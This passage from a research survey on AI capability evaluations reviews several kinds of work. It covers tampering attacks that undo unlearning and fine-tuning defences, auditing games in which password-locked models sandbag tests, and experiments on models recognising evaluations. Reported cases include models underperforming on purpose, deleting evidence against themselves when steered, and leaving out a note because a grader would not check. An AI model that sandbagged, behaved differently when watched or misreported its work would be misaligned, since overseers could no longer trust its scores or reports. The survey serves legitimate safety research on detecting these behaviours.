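Che and colleagues also asked whether a tester could use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper called this the more interesting and more indirect of the paper's two questions. An unknown attack can't be tested, so the researchers used the five known prompt attacks as stand-ins and looked for patterns across the 65 models.

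They measured how far each of 11 attacks raised the WMDP-Bio score of each of 65 models. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of attacks that account for the most variation in these increases. Three combinations accounted for 89% of it. If the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses and their effects had varied equally, three would have accounted for about 27%.

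The 89% figure probably overstates how similar the attacks are. Che and colleagues describe centring the columns but not putting them on a common scale, so the attacks with the most variable results count the most. Adversarial fine-tuning often raised scores by 0.3 or 0.4, while most prompt attacks raised them by a few hundredths. The largest component mainly separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from everything else.

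The correlations are more direct evidence. Models that were more vulnerable to changes in their activations, to pruning or to benign fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then used the results of other attacks to predict how well the worst prompt attack on a model would succeed. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose modestly, from 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks to 0.83 when the set could include tampering. Tampering did not consistently help to predict the average success of prompt attacks, probably because the results of the prompt attacks were already so closely correlated with each other (0.78 to 0.97).

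Adversarial fine-tuning was less useful as a predictor but gave a cautious estimate. The better of the two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then ran a secret prompt attack, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of them.

A cautious estimate is easy to make, though. A tester who assumed that every unlearned model still knew as much as the original would have recorded 0.70 for all of them, which is higher than every prompt result for an unlearned model in the table. Fine-tuning gave 0.57 or more for every method except TAR, so it added little to that assumption. A useful estimate would also have to separate the models that prompts can unlock from those they can't, and would have given ELM a clearly worse result than RR.

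There are other reasons for caution about the prediction:

- The 65 models come from eight methods and one base model, and versions saved from the same training run are bound to resemble each other. Che and colleagues say that the points are not independent and attach no formal test to the correlations.
- Correlations with the institute's secret attack were weaker, although pruning and benign fine-tuning still had some predictive value. Most tampering results also said little about a different biology test that the institute had written.
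- In a parallel experiment on jailbreaks, there were only nine models and no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning still did better than those attacks on eight of the nine. It did not generally do better than Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, so a strong enough prompt attack can exceed the "cautious" estimate.

### Does this matter for a closed model?

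A company that keeps its weights secret could object that its attackers can only prompt the model, so the relevant figure for RR is 0.28 rather than the 0.66 from fine-tuning.

One answer is that 0.28 is only the best result from five attacks. *REBEL* (2026) used a stronger search for prompts and got many correct WMDP-Bio answers from unlearned models that had scored close to chance under standard prompts. Testing with tampering also adds a safety margin, an idea Che and colleagues borrow from engineering.

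The weights may also leak, or the company may sell access to fine-tuning. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) lists several strong closed models that customers could fine-tune in mid-2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A provider can screen customers' training files for dangerous material, but in Che and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on harmless biology papers undid most of the unlearning.

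The objection still has some merit where there is no fine-tuning service and security is good. A developer who looked only at RR's tampering score would see almost no benefit over the original model, even though RR resisted all five prompt attacks.

### Models built to resist tampering

Several groups have tried to build open models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning, but most of these defences failed when other researchers attacked them harder. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned models protected by ten earlier defences and varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. At the lowest rate, a TAR model looked durable, still scoring only 0.31 on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps. At ten times that rate, it passed 0.60 in about 66 steps, and the RR and ELM models did so in about 23.

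Rosati and colleagues also designed a defence, SpecDef, which makes ordinary fine-tuning badly damage the model. Suppose a toy model has two weights in a row, *y* = *b* × *a* × *x*, and both weights are 1. Changing *a* to 10,000 and *b* to 0.0001 leaves every output the same. But a training step that adds 0.001 to *b* now makes the output eleven times as large, where before it would have changed it by 0.1%. To avoid this damage, the attacker has to take far smaller steps, which may be too small to teach the model anything.

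An attacker who knows about the trick can undo it. The simplest way is to multiply the two weights back together. Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit: an attacker can replace a layer that has a large multiplier *M* with *k* layers that each have a multiplier of

*M*<sup>1/*k*</sup>.

With *M* = 10,000 and *k* = 4, each layer has a multiplier of only 10, and fine-tuning works again. The model grows in proportion to *k*, so the defence makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing training.

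Defences that train a model to refuse have done no better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each pair of attack and model. It scored harmful replies from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that cost the model no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack against it. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave 0.86 and 0.93, so the weakness isn't confined to small models like the one Che and colleagues used. The 10% limit matters because a model that has lost too much ability may agree to help without being able to. Without the limit, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%.

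Fine-tuning is not always necessary, either. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that two defences against fine-tuning were also vulnerable, to varying degrees, to simple attacks that involved no training.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a better result for unlearning. After fine-tuning on 60 examples, a model with the paper's defence answered about 36% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 63% for a model with a standard unlearning method. However, fine-tuning on 60 examples is a light attack, and TAR also looked strong until other researchers varied the settings.

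O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the knowledge out from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing the 8–9% of documents that contained two or more terms from a list of biology keywords. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models with circuit breaking, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not raise their scores. To reduce the effect of test-taking tricks, they used versions of WMDP-Bio without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

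Rosati and colleagues later raised the test score of one of these filtered models from 0.41 to 0.62 in about 126 steps, at the highest learning rate they tried. They trained on questions in the style of the test, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The same training raised an ordinary Llama model from 0.48 to above 0.60 in ten steps, so some of the filtered model's gain may come from learning how to answer such questions rather than from learning biology.

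Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that an attacker supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. They point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model.

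### What a developer can claim before releasing weights

The developer of an open model needs to test what other people could turn it into. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, where they could browse the web (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The fine-tuned versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" risk level in the company's safety framework. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

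These tests support a much stronger claim than a record of refused prompts. OpenAI could say that its own staff, with some of the best training tools in the industry, had tried to make the model dangerous and had not reached the "High" level. The result is still a lower bound on the model's dangerous capability, because the staff tried only some of the possible training data and methods. Attackers can apply later methods to the same weights, and OpenAI can't recall the copies already downloaded.

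## Models trained to underperform on tests

A model may score low on a test of dangerous capabilities because it lacks the ability, because the tester used the wrong prompt, or because it is sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a game in which auditors tried to tell these cases apart. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with researchers from FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The auditors examined the same five models twice, first without permission to train them and then with it, so the game also tested how much the extra access helped.

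### Password-locked models

Researchers rarely know the best an ordinary model can do, so they test auditors by hiding a known ability in a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a secret password and to perform like a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers can measure the hidden ability by adding the password, while an auditor without it sees only the low score.

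The lock can represent several real problems. A developer might hide a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a model might underperform to pursue a goal of its own. Unlearning methods that only suppress knowledge, as many of those tested by Che and colleagues seem to have done, can accidentally have a similar effect.

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is a reasonable prompt for a French vocabulary test, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Testers can't try every reasonable prompt, so a low score shows only that the model did not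 exhibit the capability with the prompts they used.

Fine-tuning can recover hidden performance without a search for the right prompt. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations that were often wrong, or that the model could not imitate well, gave worse results however many there were. This could be a problem for abilities that no person can demonstrate.

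### The teams, the models and the rules

A red team of three or four people prepared the models and chose five tests: reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking challenges, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. The red team trained these models to resemble weaker ones, so that their mistakes would look like a real lack of ability. The benign models, which served as decoys, had to stay within 5 points of the original model's score on every test included for them, but could have odd habits that might raise false alarms.

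The blue team, also three or four people, had to find the sandbagging models. It had the weights, the test transcripts and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be benign. The rules barred it from comparing the suspect models with each other, because a real auditor may have only one. The team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%, and a referee had to rate the clarity of the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7.

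| Model | What it was | Credence, phase one | Credence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking challenges only; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

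The blue team classified one model of five correctly in phase one and two of five in phase two. Declaring all five benign would have got three right. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its credences to meet the thresholds for winning, so the credences are poor evidence of how sure its members were. The team's final credences for Maple and Oak were both 49%, just under the threshold, and it was right about only one of them.

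### Phase one: transcripts, prompts and probes

In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. It relied mainly on text.

The team read transcripts by hand and used AI tools to look for suspicious mistakes, and found none in Cedar's. In its report, the team called Cedar "the only model that should be deployed". The AI tools also raised false alarms about benign models. One tool flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible sign that the model had aimed for about half. The team distrusted Yew partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed, although Yew was a copy of the model the team was using as its honest standard. The extra layers made Yew look larger than it was, so the team had expected it to do better.

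Prompting misled the team even more. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to underperform, because a sandbagging model's score might jump in response. But Cedar gained less from the prompts than Yew or Llama 3.1 8B. Different benign models responded to different prompts, so the team could not use one trusted model to judge how much improvement was normal. Direct questions didn't help either, because the sandbagging models were no more likely than the benign ones to incriminate themselves.

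The team's only correct verdict, on Oak, was partly luck. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by 8 points with a different prompt, and the team was 75% confident that Oak was sandbagging on them, which was correct. But the team was even more confident, at 92%, that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning puzzles, and it was not. Oak's training had damaged its performance on some of those puzzles with or without the password, which may explain why the team suspected sandbagging.

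Probes gave the best evidence in this phase. The team trained them on activations recorded while a model played an honest or a dishonest character, then applied them to the test transcripts. Cedar's probe scores were clearly high on many tests, and no other model's were raised as consistently. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that the scores were lower when Cedar received its password.

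The probes also raised false alarms. Double negatives set them off in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. Maple looked suspicious because the blue team had compared its scores with a small set of ordinary conversations. A larger and more varied set would have removed that alarm. On Oak, the final-layer probe did not respond even when the team told the model to underperform, so the team ignored that probe. Because of these faults, the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the probes' results for Cedar.

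An earlier trial game suggests that text alone can be enough to detect clumsier sandbagging. The blue team had 40 person-hours and used only transcripts and prompts. It caught one of two sandbagging models by finding mistakes that looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. It missed the other but correctly cleared all three benign models, which were unmodified. However, the tool that searched for suspicious passages returned the most hits, 73, for one of the benign models.

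### Phase two: training on one correct answer

In phase two, the team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train. It took one transcript in which a Claude model solved a problem that the suspect model had struggled with. It fine-tuned the suspect on this transcript many times over and kept the version that improved most. The team could have used sixteen transcripts but chose one because it expected that to improve benign models less.

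Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team increased its credence from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try the method on Yew, or on the hacking challenges with any model. Taylor and colleagues later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points.

The extra access made the team's verdict on Oak less accurate. The team trained Oak on reasoning and programming, saw no improvement in hacking, and lowered its credence that Oak was sandbagging to 49%. On Cedar, training on one science question raised the hacking score by 17 points. Training on one test can therefore restore performance on others when a model sandbags broadly, but it may not expose a model that underperforms on a single test.

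Training also improved benign models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the team convinced that it was sandbagging, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. In tic-tac-toe, training brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always replied the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

These results show why it is easier to remove underperformance than to detect it. Let *s* be a model's ordinary score, *c* its score with the password and *t* its score after training. The improvement is

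*t* − *s* = (*c* − *s*) + (*t* − *c*).

The improvement after training combines ability the model was hiding with whatever else the training added. On the hacking challenges, the password raised Oak's score by 13 points, so 13 points of its 35-point improvement were hidden ability and the training added the other 22. On the science questions, Baobab improved by 10 points, none of which were hidden ability. An auditor without the password sees only the total improvement. Under the rules, a model with 10 points of hidden ability counted as sandbagging, so a 10-point improvement could come from a sandbagging model or from one that hid nothing.

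To remove the underperformance, an auditor only needs *t* to be at least *c*, regardless of how much of the improvement is new learning. Training on a single demonstration achieved this for both Cedar and Oak on the tests they were sandbagging. But to detect sandbagging, the auditor has to estimate the first bracket separately.

After the game, the researchers tried other white-box methods, already knowing which models were sandbagging, and none clearly solved the problem. One method added random noise to the weights, which can disrupt the mechanism that holds a model back. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the ordinary score on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 times where they weren't, with a lot of overlap. Sparse autoencoders found features related to errors and hedging in the sandbagging models. But in the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, the most active feature during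 the tests was about refusing unethical requests, which an auditor might have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging.

In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways. A developer who trains away the underperformance without noticing it would get a better capability score but miss that warning.

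### What an auditor could claim about a low score

Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores 60% on a hacking test, and a new model scores 30%. An auditor with phase-one access could report that score and the best result from any prompt tried, and could add that the transcripts and probes showed nothing suspicious. None of this would show that the model cannot reach 60%. Cedar passed the same checks on its text, and the blue team recommended it for release.

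An auditor who is allowed to train the model can test the claim more directly. If training on one correct answer to the test raises the score to 65%, the developer should treat the model as having crossed the threshold, at least for anyone who can fine-tune it, though the auditor still can't say whether the model was sandbagging. If the score stays at 35%, that is fairly good evidence against the kind of hidden ability that Cedar and Oak had.

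The phase-two claim covers only the test that the auditor trained on, as Oak's case shows. It also depends on a good demonstration. The institute points out that this may be impossible to provide for open-ended work such as research, where perfect performance is hard to show. Outside testers often lack permission to train a model, so they can make only the weaker phase-one claim.

### How far the game's results carry

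The two games together used only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Four of the models were sandbagging, and all four were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. A training method that works on only a quarter of sandbagging models would still succeed on two out of two about 6% of the time, so the success with Cedar and Oak is weak evidence by itself. It is stronger evidence because it agrees with what Greenblatt and colleagues had found with other models and tasks.

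The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so they did not need to work out when to fail. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might have to plan this in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it. It might also resist training in ways that a simple lock doesn't. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, think the artificial models could have favoured either side. They had wanted to include Willow, a model that was more likely to represent itself as sandbagging, but it wasn't ready in time.

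Later work supports the blue team's doubts about confessions and probes. *Did you lie?* (2026) put eleven yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to the game's models and to ordinary ones. The unmodified Llama 3.3 70B falsely answered yes to three, including one about whether its developer had trained it to underperform strategically, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B falsely answered yes to six. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on eight models with hidden goals. With false alarms held to about 2%, one probe caught a median of 40% of the models' lies about their goals, while the models' self-reports caught 39%. All four types of probe did worst on a model that sandbags in maths, scoring 0.60 to 0.64 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

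In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason for some false alarms. They trained a probe that perfectly separated a small sandbagging model from the model it came from, but the probe also flagged at least 99% of the examples from two harmless fine-tuned versions, so it was detecting fine-tuning in general. Probes trained against harmless versions worked well on the model they were built for, but met the researchers' standard on only one of five new training runs.

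The evidence on removing underperformance is more mixed. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) changed one direction in the activations of each of eleven password-locked models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to match an honest reference. This recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance, as much as fine-tuning did. A direction found with school science questions also brought out hidden answers about hazardous subjects. However, the direction depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, which an auditor may not know.

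Fine-tuning can also fail. Soopal and colleagues' models underperformed only when the prompt said that an audit was under way, a crude version of a model that recognises tests. Training one of them on 50 correct maths solutions whose prompts lacked that statement did not restore its accuracy under audit, which went from 4% to 1%. The model already answered such prompts normally, so the training probably had little to correct. Auditors should therefore train on prompts that match the real test as closely as possible. When good demonstrations aren't available, they may have to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own best attempts. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can train models to resist it.

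## Models that recognise when they are being tested

Soopal and colleagues' models underperformed only when the prompt stated that an audit was under way. Many commercial models often recognise a test from its contents without being told, and sometimes mention it in their replies. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It weakens any result a tester gets by querying a model, because the model may behave well only when it takes the prompt for a test.

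Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with the model that September, describes a test using 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios in which an AI assistant could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% of its replies it indicated that the situation looked like a test.

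If a random sample of 100 replies contains no misconduct, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. But a tester who wants to know how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test has fewer than 20 relevant replies, and with 20 the limit rises to about 14%. Some of those replies may also have come from a model that recognised the test without mentioning it, and a tester who sees only text has no direct way to tell.

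### How to suppress a direction

Steering lets a tester ask what the model would have done without the recognition. The tester starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. In one of Anthropic's pairs, the first prompt describes the assistant as an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second describes it as an AI having a conversation with a user. If the model's activations at the last token are *a*<sup>+</sup> for the first prompt and *a*<sup>−</sup> for the second, the steering direction is

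*v* = *a*<sup>+</sup> − *a*<sup>−</sup>.

The tester then runs the model on a honeypot and subtracts a multiple of *v* from the activations at every token:

*a*′ = *a* − *c v*.

In a toy model with two activations, the testing prompt might give (3, 1) and the conversation prompt (1, 0), so *v* = (2, 1). If the honeypot gives (4, 5) and *c* is 0.5, the steered activations are (3, 4.5).

The subtraction shifts the activations by the same amount whether or not the model had recognised a test. Subtracting "testing rather than conversation" is also the same as adding "conversation rather than testing", so steering may push the model towards treating the scenario as a chat with a real user, as well as removing any suspicion of a test.

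The tester also has to choose the strength, *c*. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effect without much damage, and used a classifier to remove garbled transcripts from the results.

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction might make it behave worse, so the experiment needs controls. Anthropic repeated the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 with ten random features from a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary of directions that some of the *AuditBench* tools used. For a later model, Anthropic built control directions from pairs of irrelevant sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving. If only the test-related directions increase misconduct, steering itself is less likely to be the cause.

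A tester with de facto white-box access could do all of this.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic suppressed 14 directions in Sonnet 4.5. Four came from pairs of prompts, and ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". During the model's training, four of the ten features had become more active on tests of misconduct.

| Test | Replies that mentioned a test | Misconduct before suppression | Misconduct after suppression |
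|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, the misconduct rate was zero or 1–5%. Suppressing the ten random features reduced these mentions less and produced no misconduct. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage prompts without steering, so even the most effective suppression did not make Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more than its predecessor.

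These are small numbers. One per cent of 100 prompts is a single reply, and 8–9% is the highest result from 14 attempts. The controls are also weaker for the four directions from pairs of prompts, because these varied in size and Anthropic matched the random features in size only to the other features.

Suppression had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Without suppression, that version mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved. With it, the model's rate of misconduct on the honeypots above sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains some of the improvement during training, and that the model also improved in ways unrelated to it.

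Several results suggest that Sonnet 4.5 can recognise a test without saying so. In one honeypot, it plays a company's AI assistant that has been leaking trade secrets to students and can delete the files before a compliance scan. Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete them and didn't mention testing. When Anthropic suppressed the direction in its activations that distinguishes testing from conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

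Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. If *z*<sub>new</sub> and *z*<sub>old</sub> are the two models' scores for the next token, the exaggerated score is

*z* = *z*<sub>new</sub> + *α*(*z*<sub>new</sub> − *z*<sub>old</sub>).

With *α* = 1, the combined model identified some honeypots as tests when Sonnet 4.5 alone did not. This method requires both models' token scores but no activations, so an auditor with generous grey-box access could use it.

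The third piece of evidence is weaker, but it was gathered without interfering with the model. Anthropic collected 1,000 honeypot replies from the earlier version and measured the activity of the four features that had grown during training. Among replies that didn't mention a test, this activity distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. Recognising the test may have affected some of these replies, but it explains little of the variation between them.

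Anthropic points out that a model could behave better when it recognises a test even if it isn't scheming to deceive its testers. Recognising the test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. Either way, the test may not predict how the model behaves in use, where that reminder may be missing.

### Smaller effects in later models

Anthropic's February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a similar experiment with four directions, all built from contrasting prompts. Anthropic built two of them from a single set of prompts, taken from a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues. Anthropic subtracted the directions in every layer, at about a tenth of the typical size of the activations in the middle of the model. This was roughly the strongest subtraction that left the model's writing intact.

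The main effect appeared in automated audits, in which another AI model invents scenarios and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Suppressing the direction that represents testing rather than conversation moderately increased misconduct. The steered model scored worse than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.5 but better than the unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Most of the increase came from cooperation with harmful instructions from users or the system prompt. The other three directions and the random controls had much smaller effects. Anthropic calls the overall increases modest.

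Steering had almost no effect on the other tests. The model almost never sabotaged research, framed someone for a crime or blackmailed anyone under any of the steering conditions. It didn't flatter users or help deceive them any more often. Its scores on two sets of biology questions stayed about the same, so there was no sign that it had been underperforming because it recognised a test.

Suppression removed mentions of testing more thoroughly than it removed the recognition. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic used an activation oracle to read the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens from each reply. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness, while unspoken awareness fell substantially but remained fairly common. The scoring probably exaggerates how common, because a single positive reading out of 50 was enough to count a reply as aware. If an oracle wrongly reported awareness 2%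 of the time, and its errors were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%

of replies from a model with no awareness at all. The fall under steering is therefore better evidence than the absolute rate.

Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, which summarises activations in words, at the start of each turn by Claude Mythos Preview, a later, more capable model. After removing audits in which the model openly mentioned evaluation, it found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of the remaining turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and awareness, usually unspoken, in 7.6%. In one scenario, a user of an illegal marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the verbaliser's summary described the exchange as a safety evaluation.

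Anthropic ran the same tool on about 2,700 turns from its employees' coding sessions and found evaluation awareness in only seven. This control makes it less likely that the verbaliser reports tests everywhere. However, ordinary coding is very different from a request for uranium, and Anthropic acknowledges that false suspicions may be more common in high-stakes use. A separate probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one must make many mistakes.

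Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a news report, says Mythos Preview appears more aware of being tested than Opus 4.6. The published rates of unspoken awareness don't show whether this is true, because Anthropic measured the two models with different tools on different scenarios.

In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also suppressed three directions related to being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when watched. As before, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, the steered model still behaved better than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering, and the monitoring direction had the largest effect. If so, the model may respond less to whether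 a situation is artificial than to whether someone is checking its work, which also happens in real use.

Suppression affected deception and the omission of important facts slightly more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, though Anthropic again described the overall effect as modest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, reports significant rates of awareness that the model does not always mention. It also covers "grader awareness", in which a model working on a task takes account of how someone will score it.

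Grader awareness also appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. Anthropic had a Claude model compare readouts of Opus 5's activations with what Opus 5 wrote. In an expense-auditing task, Opus 5 noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice, and wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and note the overlap. The readout at that point included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

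This example is not enough to estimate how often this happens, because the readouts came from an early version of Opus 5, mostly on transcripts that other monitors had already flagged. Anthropic also did not report suppressing the thought to see whether the note would return. Experiments by Karvonen and colleagues give another reason for caution, because a tool that described activations in words did not help investigators predict what would change a model's behaviour.

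### How well models can tell tests from use

An auditor can also measure whether a model distinguishes tests from real use without measuring how the distinction affects its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) compares transcripts of automated audits with transcripts of real coding sessions inside the company. It reports the probability that a randomly chosen audit scores higher for awareness of being tested than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would give 0.5.

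Anthropic used two measures of whether a model recognised that it was being tested. The first applied three steering directions as probes to 300 tokens from each transcript. The second needed only query access. At the end of the transcript, Anthropic asked the model how likely it was that the whole exchange had been artificial. This second measure may overstate what the model recognised earlier, because the question raises the suspicion and gives the model time to reason about it.

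Sonnet 5 was best, by both the probes and the model's own ratings, at recognising audits in which another AI model had invented everything, including tool results. The two measures gave different results for more realistic audits. The probes failed to distinguish real sessions from audits built from real sessions, but the ratings did somewhat better. The ratings failed on invented scenarios that ran in a working coding environment. An auditor who used only one measure could therefore have concluded that the model could not recognise a kind of test that the other measure could distinguish from real use.

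Sonnet 5 mentioned testing more often than earlier models, in about 6% of its audit transcripts. Anthropic says that evaluation awareness "has so far shown only modest behavioral effects". Its tests on Sonnet 5 measured this awareness but didn't suppress it, so they don't show how much it changed the model's behaviour.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to make its tests of Opus 5 more realistic, and Anthropic published the findings in the model's system card. The institute could read the model's full reasoning but reported no work on its activations. In scenarios that gave Opus 5 a chance to sabotage safety research, the model mentioned that it might be in a test 9.8% of the time and did not sabotage anything. In another test, the institute started the model partway through an act of sabotage, and the model actively continued in 2 of 1,482 runs.

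Still, Opus 5 could recognise tests very well when asked. Given a real transcript and an artificial copy, it identified the real one 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. A model that rarely mentions being tested may therefore just have had no reason to raise the subject. The institute says it can't be confident that good behaviour in its tests represents behaviour in deployment, because models may act on awareness they don't mention.

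### Other explanations for the steering results

Steering might increase misconduct simply by impairing the model's reasoning. In the honeypot with the leaked trade secrets, the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such an act, and Anthropic mentions damaged reasoning as one possible explanation. The random controls and Opus 4.6's steady biology scores are evidence against this explanation, although a model can keep its knowledge of biology and still lose some of its judgement.

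More random controls would help, because a test-related direction that was no different in kind from ten random ones would still have a 1 in 11 chance of producing the most misconduct. A tester could run hundreds of random directions, keep those that damage ordinary reasoning as much as the test-related direction does, and see how often they produce the same misconduct.

A direction might also represent something besides testing. If "testing" prompts also activate a model's representations of ethics, subtracting the direction removes some of those too. Anthropic considers this less likely for Sonnet 4.5 because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. This reasoning is weaker for one of the directions in Mythos Preview, which came from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when unobserved.

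A tester could check whether the direction represents only test recognition by suppressing it in real sessions where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If so, the model's conduct should hardly change, because there is little to remove. If misconduct rises as much as it does in the honeypots, the steering is removing something else or damaging the model.

A model may recognise misuse partly by recognising tests, and this alternative explanation is the hardest to dismiss. A message from a stranger who wants uranium looks suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. If suspecting a test leads the model to refuse in both cases, its caution will carry over to real use, and suppressing its recognition of tests will make it look less safe than it is. Anthropic raises this possibility for Opus 4.6. It fits the results, since the largest increases were in cooperation with misuse.

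Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the card, that this shouldn't be very difficult to test. One way would be to collect real attempts at misuse and see whether the same directions are active. If they are, and the model refuses, the caution carries over. The coding sessions used as a control for Mythos Preview don't test this, because they were ordinary work. Developers have suitable conversations in their records, but outside testers generally don't, and privacy rules may limit what developers can share.

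### When the developer runs the experiment

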